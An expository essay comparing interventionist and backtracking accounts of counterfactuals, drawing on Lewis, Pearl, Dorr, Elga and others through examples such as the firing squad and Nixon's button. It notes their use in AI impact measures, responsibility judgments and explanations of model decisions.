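# Interventionist and Backtracking Counterfactuals in AI Impact Measures, Responsibility and Explanation

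## Two ways to suppose that something had gone differently

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have been true if something had been different, such as "if the driver had braked earlier, the car would have stopped in time". Its "if" part is called the antecedent. Philosophers use counterfactuals to analyse causation, explanation and rational choice. In AI, they matter in at least three places: penalties that discourage an agent from causing side effects, judgments about who or what is responsible for a harm, and explanations of why a model decided as it did.

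There are two main accounts of how to evaluate a counterfactual. On the interventionist account, one changes the event that the antecedent describes, leaves everything before it as it was, and works out the consequences. On the backtracking account, one keeps the causal laws as they were and changes the earlier conditions so that, under those laws, the event comes out differently. The philosopher David Lewis gave the interventionist account its classic defence in the 1970s, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl later gave it a mathematical form. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) presented the first general formal version of the backtracking account.

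Counterfactuals differ from ordinary "if" sentences about what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) shows the difference with a pair of sentences. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false as far as anyone knows, because Oswald seems to have acted alone. The first sentence is about who killed Kennedy, given that he was killed, while the second is about a different course of events in which he may well have lived.

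A counterfactual "if" can have two meanings. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, imagines two people talking about a jump from a tall building with no safety net below. One says that if the other jumped, they would die. The other, who does not want to die, replies that if they jumped, there would be a net and they would live. Neither claim seems false, yet they cannot both be true on the same reading of "if". The first speaker holds the missing net fixed and reasons forward from the jump to its result. The second holds their own wish to live fixed and reasons back from the jump to the net that must already have been there.

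### The determinism dilemma

The two readings come apart most sharply if the world is deterministic. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, defines determinism as the claim that every truth follows from the laws of nature together with a complete description of any initial stretch of history. Suppose that this is so, and that you did not blink a moment ago. What would have been the case if you had? Three assumptions look safe:

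- **Past:** some initial stretch of history would still have been exactly as it was.
- **Laws:** the actual laws of nature would still have been true.
- **Closure:** whatever follows from things that would have been true would itself have been true.

Together they have an absurd consequence. Under determinism, the early history and the laws jointly entail everything that happened, including the fact that you did not blink. By Closure, then, if you had blinked, you would not have blinked. The same argument works for any other truth, so if you had blinked, nothing would have been different.

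One could accept that conclusion and say that counterfactuals are useless in a deterministic world. Dorr thinks this is implausible, since people reason well about what a row of dominoes would do if one fell, without first asking whether dominoes are deterministic. One could instead reject Closure. Dorr admits that very general versions of the principle have problems with impossible antecedents and infinite sets of premises, but the argument needs only a version restricted to possible antecedents and finitely many premises. Gallow nevertheless rejects Closure, and offers a theory on which neither the laws nor the distant past would have been different. Most of the debate, however, has been over whether a law would have been broken, by what Lewis called a small miracle, or earlier conditions would have been different, which is Dorr's view.

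The dilemma remains even if physics is indeterministic. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that it arises for any deterministic *model* of the world, and the standard models of causal reasoning in computer science have a deterministic core.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables with one equation for each, stating how its causes and the background conditions produce its value. Pearl, in *Reasoning with Cause and Effect*, defines it as a triple (U, V, F). U is a set of background variables, whose values come from outside the model. V is a set of variables whose values the model determines. F contains one function for each variable in V:

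Vᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

PAᵢ stands for the "parents" of Vᵢ, the other variables in V that directly affect it, and Uᵢ stands for the background variables that directly affect it. The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, not the reverse. Pearl treats each equation as a separate mechanism that could break or change while the others kept working.

If no variable is among its own causes, even indirectly, then each setting u of the background variables fixes the value of everything else. Here the equations correspond to the laws, and u to the initial conditions. Uncertainty enters as a probability distribution P(U) over the background, and the probability of an event is the total probability of the settings that produce it:

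P(Y = y) = Σ P(u), summed over every u for which Y(u) = y

If we hold the equations and the background u fixed, X has only one possible value. To suppose that X had another value, we must change either an equation or u.

In Pearl's account, the intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. Yₓ(u) denotes the value Y then takes when the background variables have the values u, and Pearl defines "Y would have been y, had X been x" to mean that Yₓ(u) = y. Since X no longer depends on its former causes, its new value carries no information about them, and only variables downstream of X can change.

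In practice nobody observes the whole background. One has some evidence e about what happened, and computes the counterfactual in three steps:

1. **Abduction.** Use the evidence to update beliefs about the background, from P(U) to P(U | e).
2. **Action.** Replace the equation for the antecedent variable, as do(X = x) requires.
3. **Prediction.** Solve the altered model, using the updated beliefs about the background from the first step.

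### The firing squad

Pearl's standard illustration is a two-man firing squad. A court decides whether to order an execution (U). If it does, the captain signals (C), and on the signal riflemen A and B both shoot. The prisoner dies (D) if at least one of them shoots. Writing 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the model is:

C := U
A := C
B := C
D := A or B

In fact the captain signalled, both men shot and the prisoner is dead. What would have happened if A had not shot?

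In the abduction step of the interventionist reading, the captain's signal implies that the court gave the order, so U = 1. (The prisoner's death alone would imply this too, since in this model nobody shoots without a signal and the captain never signals without an order.) The action step replaces A := C with A := 0, as if A had disobeyed or the rifle had jammed, and leaves the other three equations unchanged. In the prediction step, U is still 1, so the captain still signals, B still shoots, and D = (0 or 1) = 1, which means the prisoner still dies.

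The backtracking reading starts from the same evidence and the same conclusion that in fact U = 1, but it leaves all four equations unchanged. An asterisk marks values in the counterfactual situation. For A* to be 0, the background U* must also be 0, because A* equals C* and C* equals U*. The captain therefore gives no signal, B does not shoot either, and D* = (0 or 0) = 0. The prisoner is alive because the court never ordered the execution.

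| | What happened | A had not shot, by intervention | A had not shot, by backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court orders (U) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Captain signals (C) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A shoots | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B shoots | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prisoner dies (D) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Backtracking gives a single answer here because the model has one background variable with two possible values. In larger models, several backgrounds may make the antecedent true. The modeller then needs a backtracking conditional, which gives the probability of each alternative background given the actual one.

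Von Kügelgen and colleagues work through the example both ways and decline to call either answer correct. They suggest that a historian would ask which is the smaller departure from what happened, a soldier who disobeys or a captain who never signals. A historian who chose the silent captain would then have to ask whether the captain defied the court or the court gave no order.

In *Transporting the Past*, Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026) describe a less dramatic case with the same structure, a factory in which one stop signal has halted two production lines. If line A had kept running, would line B have kept running too? Under an intervention on line A, the signal is still on, so line B stays stopped. Under backtracking, line A could have kept running only if there had been no signal, so line B would have kept running too. Liu and colleagues hold that the choice between the two depends on whether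 the question concerns an outside manipulation of line A or an alternative history in which the machinery worked as it always does.

### Conditional probabilities, predictions and counterfactuals

A counterfactual is easy to confuse with a conditional probability, which is how strongly one should believe something about the actual world after learning some fact, and with the predicted effect of an action. Pearl also gives a variant of the firing squad that shows how the three differ. Suppose the court orders the execution with probability p, and A may also pull the trigger out of nervousness, with probability q, whatever the court decides. A's equation becomes A := C or W, where W = 1 means that A is nervous enough to fire. For illustration, let p = 0.5 and q = 0.1.

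Suppose someone learns only that A did not shoot. Then A had no signal, so B had none either, and the conditional probability that the prisoner is alive is 1.

Now suppose that someone who knows nothing about the court's decision plans to disable A's rifle beforehand. The disabled rifle is no evidence about that decision. The prisoner will live if there is no order, which has probability 1 − p = 0.5. This is the predicted effect of do(A = 0).

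Finally, suppose that the prisoner is known to be dead, and someone asks how probable it is that he would be alive if A had not shot. On the interventionist reading, he would be alive only if the court gave no order and A shot out of nerves. The prisoner dies with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.55, and he dies from A's nerves alone with probability q(1 − p) = 0.05. The probability that he would be alive is therefore 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. It is low because his death is strong evidence that the court gave the order, and therefore that B shot too.

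The last case differs from the plan to disable the rifle in the kind of fact one starts from. Pearl compares it with the sentence "the captain gave no signal; if A decides to shoot, the prisoner will die". A's shooting cannot affect whether the captain signalled, so one can add that fact directly to the altered model. In the last case, however, the antecedent might reverse the known fact, the prisoner's death, so one must first use the death to infer the background conditions and then alter the model. This is why abduction comes before action. Pearl adds that in most everyday counterfactuals, the speaker already knows an outcome that the antecedent could have changed.

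On the backtracking reading, the answer to the last question is 1, the same as the conditional probability. The two match because only one background in this small model (no order, steady nerves) keeps A from shooting. In a model where several backgrounds keep A from shooting, the backtracking answer can differ from the probability that the prisoner survives given only that A held fire, because it can also depend on what actually happened.

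### Three uses in AI

An impact measure, or side-effect penalty, is a term that designers subtract from an agent's reward according to how much its behaviour changes the world. It is meant to stop a cleaning robot, for example, from breaking a vase that nobody mentioned in its instructions. Comparing the room before and after is not enough, because some changes have nothing to do with the robot, such as flowers wilting or people moving chairs. Designers therefore need a baseline, and a natural one is what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. Because the robot did act, nobody can observe this baseline, so designers have to use a counterfactual.

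Attributing responsibility means judging whether an outcome came about because of what a person or a system did. *Counterfactual Reasoning*, a section of the online AI textbook at artint.info, gives the example of a self-driving car that has had an accident. Would the accident have happened if the car had turned left instead of braking, or had used its horn? If nothing it could have done would have helped, perhaps the accident was not its fault. According to the textbook, one reason to have several people in a firing squad is that each can think of a similar counterfactual, that the prisoner would have died anyway.

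Someone who asks for an explanation of a model's decision often wants to know what would have led to a different one. For example, a bank whose model refuses a loan might tell the applicant that the model would have approved it if their income had been $5,000 higher. The bank can easily run the model on a higher income, but it is harder to say what the rest of the application would have looked like. Von Kügelgen and colleagues identify this as the core problem for explanations of this kind. An applicant with a higher income would probably have had larger savings, and might have had a different job.

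## The case for keeping the past fixed

The philosophical defence of the interventionist reading began with a puzzle about which facts one may hold fixed. Someone who says that a match would have lit if they had struck it assumes that the match was dry and the room had oxygen. Nelson Goodman, who posed the problem in 1947, called such facts "cotenable" with the antecedent. But a fact is cotenable only if it would still have been true had the antecedent been true, which is itself a counterfactual, so an account of counterfactuals built on cotenability is circular.

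Collins, Hall and Paul, in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, credit Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) with the way out. Both start from possible worlds, which are complete ways for things to be, and order them by their similarity to the actual world. For Stalnaker, "if A, it would be that C" is true when C is true at the closest world where A is true. Lewis allowed for ties, and for cases in which no world is closest. His condition, for an antecedent A that is true at some possible world, is:

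"If A were true, C would be true" is true if and only if some world where A and C both hold is closer to the actual world than any world where A holds and C does not.

Stalnaker's and Lewis's versions differ over a fair coin that nobody tossed. On Stalnaker's version, there is a single closest world where the coin is tossed, so either "it would have landed heads" or "it would have landed tails" must be true. On Lewis's version, worlds where it lands heads and worlds where it lands tails can be equally close, and then both claims are false.

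The ordering also explains why adding a condition to the antecedent can turn a true counterfactual into a false one. The match would light if someone struck it, but not if someone struck it in a room without oxygen. The closest world where someone strikes the match has oxygen, and the closest one where someone strikes it without oxygen is farther away. Collins and colleagues compare this with towns. The nearest town with a bank may have no hardware store, while the nearest town with both a bank and a restaurant has one.

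This leaves open which similarities count and whether a shared past matters more than an unbroken law. Lewis argued in 1979 that the shared past matters more.

### Jim, Jack and the quarrel

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, borrows an example from P. B. Downing. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask so soon after a quarrel. So if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, who is usually generous, would help.

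Lewis thinks that either conclusion can be right, though not both at once, because counterfactuals are vague and context determines how to make them precise. On what he calls the standard resolution, the quarrel still happened and Jim has somehow overcome his pride. A backtracking argument creates a special context in which cooperative listeners let the past vary, and there it is correct to say that there would have been no quarrel. But listeners soon return to the standard resolution. If the conversation turns to whether Jim loses anything by being proud, they say that he doesn't, since Jack would have refused anyway. Lewis also notes that backtracking counterfactuals tend to be phrased with "would have to have been" rather than "would have been".

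On the standard resolution, later events depend on earlier ones but not the other way round. Lewis calls this the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence. He argues that the future seems open and the past fixed because different suppositions about the present lead to different futures but leave the past the same.

Lewis's theory of causation also needed the asymmetry. He held that one event causes another when a chain of counterfactual dependence links them. In the simplest case, the second event would not have happened if the first had not. If backtracking is allowed, this theory gives the wrong causes in the firing squad example. Had rifleman A not shot, the captain would not have signalled, so A's shot would count as a cause of the signal that prompted it. B would not have shot either, so A's shot would also count as a cause of B's, although both were effects of the same signal. Lewis had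 rejected older theories of causation based on regular succession partly because he doubted that they could distinguish causes from effects and by-products, and a backtracking reading would have given his own theory the same fault.

Collins and colleagues add that such a theory must have a principled way to exclude backtracking. Holding fixed everything that the antecedent event does not cause would give the right answers, but it would be circular in a theory meant to explain causation.

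### The transition period

Lewis first considers a rule that simply stipulates a fixed past. To evaluate a counterfactual whose antecedent A concerns a time t, consider every world that meets four conditions:

- A is true there.
- The world matches ours exactly until shortly before t.
- It obeys our laws after t.
- In between, and at t itself, it differs from ours no more than A requires.

The counterfactual is true if C holds at all of these worlds.

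The short stretch before t is the transition period. Without it, a match a foot from the striking surface would have to cross that distance instantly. Lewis therefore lets the immediate past vary. He hopes it does not vary in any definite way, since a definite dependence of the past on the present could look like backward causation.

The part of the past that has to change may not be short. In *The Temporal Asymmetry of Counterfactuals*, Tomkow and Vihvelin consider the claim that John F. Kennedy would have won a second term if he had run for one. Kennedy had to be alive to run in 1964, so evaluating the claim means going back to before the assassination. At least one backtracking counterfactual is therefore clearly true, namely that if Kennedy had run again, he would have to have survived 1963. If the general rule is to go back "far enough to remove whatever would have been different", Goodman's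 circle returns. Lewis can still keep the more distant past fixed, but someone has to decide where that past ends.

Lewis had other reasons not to simply stipulate that the past stays fixed. The rule does not cover antecedents that concern no particular time, such as "if kangaroos had no tails". It also excludes backward causation in advance, although careful readers think they can make sense of time travel stories. He wanted a measure of similarity between worlds that treated past and future alike but still produced the asymmetry, given how our world happens to be.

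### Nixon and the button

The philosopher Kit Fine raised an objection that any such measure must answer. In his example, President Nixon had a button that would launch a nuclear attack, but never pressed it. It seems true that if he had pressed it, a nuclear holocaust would have followed. But a world in which he presses it and a fault stops the signal seems much more like ours than a world in ruins. If the world with the fault is the closest one, the counterfactual is false.

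Lewis replies that offhand judgments of similarity are the wrong guide. One should begin with counterfactuals that are clearly true and work out which similarity relation would make them so. Let w₀ be a deterministic world in which the button works and Nixon never presses it. Lewis compares four worlds in which he does press it, at time t:

- **w₁** matches w₀ exactly until shortly before t. Then a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, against the laws of w₀. He presses the button, everything afterwards follows the laws, and the holocaust happens.
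- **w₂** contains no violation of the laws. Two worlds that obey the same deterministic laws are alike either always or never, so w₂ differs from w₀ at every moment, however remote.
- **w₃** begins like w₁, but a second small miracle stops the signal in the wire. There is no holocaust. Nixon's fingerprints are still on the button, the click is on tape, and he remembers what he did.
- **w₄** also begins like w₁, but the second miracle removes every trace of the press as well as the signal. From then on w₄ matches w₀ exactly.

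If the counterfactual is to be true, w₁ must be the closest. Lewis gets this result by ranking four considerations:

1. It matters most to avoid big, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Next, the region of space and time in which the two worlds match perfectly should be as large as possible.
3. After that comes the avoidance of small, local violations of law.
4. Approximate similarity matters little or not at all, even in things that people care about greatly.

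| | Big violations | Perfect match with w₀ | Small violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | none | until shortly before t | one |
| w₂ | none | never | none |
| w₃ | none | until shortly before t | two |
| w₄ | one | until shortly before t, and again from soon after | one |

The first criterion eliminates w₄, because its cover-up needs different kinds of miracle for the fingerprints, the tape, Nixon's memory, and so on. The second eliminates w₂, which matches w₀ nowhere. The third ranks w₃ below w₁ because w₃ needs an extra miracle, and its only advantage is approximate similarity, which the fourth criterion discounts. That leaves w₁, in which the holocaust occurs.

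Lewis also has a practical reason for ranking w₂ low, which he takes from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. If worlds like w₂ were the closest, nobody would know enough about the altered past to tell which counterfactuals were true.

The fourth criterion is the least settled. Collins and colleagues give an example from Sidney Morgenbesser. Someone turns down a bet on a coin toss, and the coin then lands on the side that would have won. "You would have won" seems true, even if the toss was pure chance. But it is true only if the coin lands the same way in the closest world where they accept the bet, which is a similarity in what happens after the antecedent.

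### Does physics supply the asymmetry?

The four criteria do not mention the direction of time. Lewis traces the asymmetry to the fact that departing from our world's history takes only a small miracle, while rejoining it perfectly takes an enormous one. An event leaves many separate traces, and he thinks it plausible that many different sets of them would each guarantee, given the laws, that the event happened. For a world without the event to rejoin ours, miracles would have to break all of those links. Earlier events rarely determine a later one so many times over. Even when two bullets hit a victim at once, the death has only two sufficient causes. A world containing a single atom would lack this difference, and Lewis accepts that it would lack the asymmetry too.

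Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that it can be just as easy for a possible world to rejoin our history as to leave it. In his example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it has cooked. Lewis would expect that a world in which she never cracked the egg could match ours perfectly after 8:05 only through a huge miracle, which would have to produce the cooked egg, Gretta's memory of cracking it and perhaps a neighbour's video. Elga instead constructs such a world by taking the state of ours at 8:05, shifting a few molecules in the pan, and running the laws backwards.

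If the unaltered state is run backward, the egg uncooks, and precisely coordinated vibrations in the pan and the air converge on it and throw it up into its shell. Only a tiny, thinly scattered fraction of the microscopic arrangements that look like a cooked egg in a hot pan lead to this, and the right small shift produces an arrangement outside that fraction. The shifted molecules disturb their neighbours, the disturbance spreads, and the converging waves never form. As the backward run continues, the egg sits in the pan, gets cold and eventually rots. Seen in the usual order, it began as a puddle of rotten slime, became fresher and warmer, and by 8:05 looked as if somebody had just cooked it. It was never cracked, so every trace of the cracking is false. This world has one small miracle and shares our whole future, and by Lewis's criteria it is no less close than a world with one small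 miracle that shares our past. Elga adds that milk mixing into coffee and glass shattering are just as fragile in reverse.

Defenders of Lewis can add to the criteria for similarity. Collins and colleagues call the problem serious but warn against overstating it, since one could also give weight to how entropy (roughly, disorder) develops over a world's whole history. In *Fried Eggs, Thermodynamics, and the Special Sciences* (2011), Dunn proposes that similarity should take account of the laws of the special sciences, among which he counts the Second Law of Thermodynamics, so that an egg un-rotting would be a serious violation of law. Both repairs seem to work, but they rely on a quantity that already distinguishes past from future, so they give up some of the neutrality Lewis wanted.

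*David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time* (Pruss 2003) offers another reply to Elga. "Gretta did not crack the egg" can be true in many ways, but people who say it have in mind an intact egg that she left alone, not one that was never whole. Pruss admits that Lewis could not give this reply, because Lewis meant his theory to cover antecedents of every kind.

Pruss also has his own objection, which does not depend on negative antecedents. Suppose the antecedent is that a certain neuron fires in Nixon's brain. In w₁, it fires without its normal causes, and events then follow the laws. Lewis did not consider the mirror image of w₁, a world that matches ours from shortly *after* the firing and in which the neuron fires without its normal effects. Each miracle separates one event from the events that the laws connect to it, and Pruss finds no neutral reason to call either miracle larger. If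 the universe has a finite past and an infinite future, the mirror world does better on the second criterion, because it matches ours for longer. Pruss thinks it absurd that cosmology should affect everyday counterfactuals at all.

Pruss argues that the Nixon example seems clear because it is easy to imagine a small change just before the press that would have led to it, namely a different thought in Nixon's mind. If the button were in a sealed container that nobody could open, there would be no such obvious place for a miracle. People mostly ask about choices and actions, where there is an obvious place for one, and Pruss thinks they pick these antecedents partly because they already believe that causes come before effects. On this view, the asymmetry that Lewis hoped to derive is already present in his choice of examples.

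Elga and Pruss attack Lewis's explanation of the asymmetry. They do not show that ordinary counterfactuals let the past vary, and Pruss uses the same physics against a rival theory that does. Bennett had proposed changing the state of the world at the time of the antecedent as little as possible and then running the laws in both directions. Imagine a dropped egg that lies in pieces on the floor. If its largest piece of shell lay a quarter of an inch to one side, it would still have come from an egg. But if one moves only that piece and runs the laws backwards, the shell does not reassemble, and Bennett's theory implies that the piece never belonged to an egg. (Dorr and Barry Loewer have since defended other accounts that keep the laws.)

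### Changing an equation instead of breaking a law

Pearl keeps the past fixed by rule, within a causal model. An intervention on X replaces Lewis's small miracle, and it cannot affect anything upstream of X. Pearl needs no transition period and no comparison between the miracles required to leave our history and those required to rejoin it. Elga's egg therefore poses no problem for his method.

Pearl's approach has the circularity that Lewis wanted to avoid. Its equations already specify what causes what, so they cannot be used to explain causation to someone who lacks the idea. This matters less for Pearl's own project, which is to compute answers from causal knowledge that people already have.

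One of Pruss's cases shows an advantage of evaluating counterfactuals by changing equations in a causal model. Nixon has pressed the nuclear button, but a thousand secret Soviet devices, each sufficient on its own, have cut the cable. Surely, if none of the devices had gone off, there would have been a holocaust. On Lewis's criteria, however, stopping all the devices takes a great many miracles, whereas a change to a single neuron could have kept Nixon from pressing the button, leaving the devices no signal to react to. The world where Nixon doesn't press the button is therefore closer, so the theory backtracks to his decision and makes the counterfactual false. In a causal model, one sets all thousand devices to "off" and leaves the decision alone. The number of equations changed doesn't matter, so the signal gets through and the counterfactual is true.

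The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* describe a related disagreement. Suppose C causes E both directly and through many intermediate events. The disagreement is about whether E would have happened if none of the intermediate events had. If interventions prevent those events, C still occurs and produces E directly. On a natural extension of Lewis's theory, removing C may take a smaller miracle than removing each intermediate event separately, in which case neither C nor E would happen.

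### How far the two semantics agree

In 1998 David Galles and Pearl claimed that, for models without feedback, the causal framework puts no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond those in Lewis's. Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, found this claim correct only in a limited sense.

Suppose lightning has struck a forest (L = 1), an arsonist has dropped a match (M = 1), and the forest is burning (F = 1). If either source is enough to start the fire, the equation is F := max(L, M), and the closest world without the match is (L = 1, M = 0, F = 1). If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation is F := min(L, M), and the closest such world is (L = 1, M = 0, F = 0). The equations in effect define an ordering of worlds by closeness. Halpern proves that such an ordering exists for every model without feedback. For a background u and an intervention do(X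 = x), his construction takes the solution of the altered equations as the closest world to the actual one in which X = x. The resulting ordering agrees with the model on every counterfactual whose antecedent assigns values to one or more variables. Halpern also proves the converse for orderings in which the variables can be ranked so that setting a later one never changes an earlier one.

Other orderings satisfy fewer rules than causal models do. One such rule is what Galles and Pearl call reversibility. It applies when X is set to some value. If also setting W = w would make Y = y, and setting Y = y instead would make W = w, then Y = y must already hold with X set alone. Causal models without feedback always satisfy this rule, but Halpern constructs an ordering of worlds that violates it. Three variables are all 0 in the actual world (0, 0, 0), the next closest world is (1, 0, 0), and the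 one after that is (1, 1, 1). Setting only the first variable to 1 leaves the other two at 0, but also setting either of them to 1 makes the remaining one 1.

With feedback the agreement can fail completely. Halpern describes a model in which every intervention has exactly one solution, and in which:

- setting X₁ = 1 gives X₂ = 1 and X₃ = 0;
- setting X₂ = 1 gives X₃ = 1 and X₁ = 0;
- setting X₃ = 1 gives X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0.

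No ordering of worlds can produce this pattern. Take a closest world in which at least one of the three variables is 1, and suppose X₁ = 1 there. It is then also a closest world with X₁ = 1, so X₂ = 1 and X₃ = 0 there. But then it is a closest world with X₂ = 1 too, so X₃ = 1, which is a contradiction. The same argument works if X₂ = 1 or X₃ = 1. Halpern doubts that any interesting real situation has this structure, so the practical loss may be small.

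A closest-world semantics does not by itself favour a fixed past. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, show this with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. An ordering of worlds can respect every equation in the model and still make the closest world where Billy does not throw one where Suzy does not throw either. The bottle survives in that world because the background has changed. Adding to the antecedent that the background is as it actually was prevents this backtracking. The argument for a fixed past therefore needs another basis, such as Lewis's ranking or the role of counterfactuals in causation.

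### "Or", nested "ifs" and Fisher's objection

Interventions suit antecedents that specify exactly which variables take which values. The antecedent "if A or B had refused to shoot" leaves open who refused, and therefore which equation to change. Lewis's theory applies to this antecedent without any addition.

Briggs (2012), in *Interventionist counterfactuals*, extends the causal semantics to counterfactuals with "or" in the antecedent. On Briggs's rule, "if A or B, then C" is true when C would hold under an intervention that made A true, under one that made B true, and under one that made both true. To keep this rule, Briggs gives up the free substitution of logically equivalent antecedents. "Someone strikes the match" is logically equivalent to "someone strikes it with oxygen present, or strikes it without", so with substitution the rule would lead from "it would light if someone struck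 it" to "it would light if someone struck it without oxygen". Halpern and Pass object that it is unclear why the rule is appropriate, and that Briggs does not try to justify it.

Pearl's *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* handles "or" in antecedents by imaging, which moves probability from worlds where the antecedent is false to worlds where it is true. Lassiter's *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals* argues that combining interventions with a separate account of "or" still yields several incorrect predictions about what people mean, so how to handle these antecedents remains an open problem.

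Counterfactuals inside counterfactuals cause further trouble. In Briggs's extended language modus ponens is invalid: "if P, then Q" and "P" can both be true while "Q" is false. The firing squad can illustrate this with the sentence "if A had shot, then if the captain had not signalled, the prisoner would have died". To evaluate it, one first replaces A's equation with A := 1, which cuts A off from the captain, and then sets C = 0. A still shoots and the prisoner dies, so the whole sentence is true. A did in fact shoot. Yet "if the captain had not signalled, the prisoner would have died" is false in the original model, where neither man shoots without a signal.

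Most causal-model theories require that, to evaluate a counterfactual, one make the variables in the antecedent independent of their causes. Fisher (2017), in *Causal counterfactuals are not interventionist counterfactuals*, calls such theories strictly interventionist and argues from a class of counterexamples that this requirement is a limitation. The paper also offers a reply to Briggs's case against modus ponens. In the firing squad, modus ponens fails because A is cut off from the captain even though A had already shot on the captain's signal. One possible repair is to change an equation only if the antecedent is not already true. A := C then stays in place, the missing signal stops both men, and the nested sentence is false, as modus ponens requires. This repair keeps the past fixed and gives up only the assumption that supposing an event always means detaching it from its causes.

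Fisher's companion paper, *Counterlegal dependence and causation's arrows* (2017), compares the theories on two harder kinds of sentence. Lewis's ordering handles counterlegals well but backtracking counterfactuals badly. Counterlegals suppose that the laws of nature were different, as in "if gravity varied with the inverse cube of distance".

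## The case for keeping the laws fixed

Some counterfactuals that reason from a later event back to an earlier one seem plainly true. Two of Fisher's examples are that if an infant had been born earlier, it would have been conceived earlier, and that if a man called Scotty were in Australia now, he would have travelled there beforehand. People who accept these counterfactuals don't imagine a miraculously short pregnancy or Scotty appearing in Australia without a journey.

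Julian Reiss (2009) claims that historians reason this way too, writing in *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments, and Singular Causal Analysis in History* that "counterfactuals in history are backtracking". For example, what would have followed if Britain had gone to war over Czechoslovakia in 1938 depends on why Britain would have fought. A government that had rearmed faster since 1935 would have fought a different war from one that changed its mind overnight, so a historian has to find a plausible route to the antecedent before working out its consequences. That route may begin several years earlier, but it doesn't change events from centuries before.

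### How far back the change begins

Khoo proposes in *Backtracking counterfactuals, revisited* that context determines how much of the past may vary. In a version of the jump example with no safety net, Smith steps back from the edge of a roof, and a friend says that Smith would have died if he had jumped. Beth replies that Smith was rational, wanted to live and could see the ground, so if he had jumped, there would already have been a net and he would have lived. Hearers first accept the friend's reading, and accept Beth's only after she mentions the net.

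On Khoo's theory, context supplies a past time t from which histories may diverge. To evaluate "if A, then C", one considers the worlds where A is true and which:

- match the actual world exactly up to t;
- obey every actual causal regularity that concerns only times after t;
- preserve any salient later fact that would still have come about in the same way.

The counterfactual is true if C holds in all of them. If t is just before the jump, there is no net and Smith dies. If t is early enough, it is not yet settled whether there is a net. Beth has just drawn attention to Smith's good sense, his wish to live and his view of the ground, so those facts stay fixed. Together they allow a jump only if there is a net.

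Khoo explains the preference for a late t by how people interpret each other. Hearers assume that speakers are trying to say true things, and a claim about all the histories still possible at t is generally more likely to be true if t is late, because fewer histories remain possible as time passes. But a claim about whether there would have been a net makes little sense if t falls after that was settled. Beth's remark therefore moves t back, and t stays there for her next sentence.

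This explains how Beth can be right, but it does not keep the laws fixed, because on the default reading Khoo still allows a small break in the causal regularities at t. The reason is the determinism dilemma. No world where Smith jumps can both obey every deterministic law and match our history exactly up to some time. Khoo concludes that if we kept all the laws, ordinary counterfactuals would either be trivially true or allow the whole of history to be different. The argument assumes that histories must match exactly, which Dorr denies.

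### Frank's glass of water

Dorr argues that even ordinary, forward-looking counterfactuals hold the laws fixed. In his example, Frank, a philosopher of physics, has spent his career defending a law, L, which is in fact true, simple and deterministic. He is debating Nancy, who thinks that L has rare exceptions, and nobody has put a glass of water on his lectern. If the past would have been exactly the same whatever anyone did, a glass of water could have got there only through a violation of L. Dorr rejects the consequence that if someone had given Frank some water, his life's work would have been a mistake and Nancy would have been right.

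Dorr finds this absurd, and thinks the absurdity is even clearer to people who don't know what Frank works on. That makes it hard to explain the absurdity by appeal to a special context in which everyone is thinking about physics. The view would also let Frank console himself after any foolish act with the thought that if he had refrained, his whole career would have been wasted.

A defender of Lewis might reverse the example and use it against Dorr. In this version, someone has staked a career on a description of the early universe which, together with the laws, rules out a glass on the lectern. On Dorr's view, a glass of water there would have proved that person wrong. But no human being could formulate such a description, because it would have to specify a vast number of quantities to an absurd number of decimal places. The closest humanly possible case is Lavinia, who has devoted her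 career to the claim that the state of the early universe excluded a glass from this very lectern. Dorr accepts that a glass of water would have refuted her, and finds nothing very odd in that, given what she chose to bet her career on.

The argument therefore depends on our laws being much simpler than our initial conditions. Dorr accepts this. If there could be a world with enormously complex laws and simple initial conditions, Dorr would hold its initial conditions fixed rather than its laws.

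### How small the differences can be

Keeping the laws means changing the past all the way back. Lewis doubted that a law-abiding world could stay close to ours for long and then differ in the required way, because little differences grow into big ones. Dorr's answer begins with a mathematical property of the best deterministic theories. Let Φ(x, p) be the state that the laws produce from state p after a time x, and let d measure how dissimilar two states are. Both functions are continuous (for d, this is a plausible assumption). So for any initial state p, any length of time t and any tolerance ε > 0, there is a region around p such that every p′ in it satisfies:

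d(Φ(x, p′), Φ(x, p)) < ε for all x from 0 to t

If the past is finite, a world that starts close enough to ours will stay as close as we like for as long as we like.

Dorr still has to show that Nixon presses the button in some such world. The growth of small differences helps, because histories that are almost indistinguishable until a moment before the press can lead to very different futures just after it. Microscopic details decide where a roulette ball lands, so the histories that stay very close to ours until the spin should include some in which it lands on each number. The same should hold for the firing of neurons, and therefore for decisions. Dorr supports this last step with a conjecture from statistical mechanics that, given the large-scale present, the large-scale future is approximately independent of the large-scale past. The conjecture is unproven, but the equations that physicists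 derive with its help have been very accurate.

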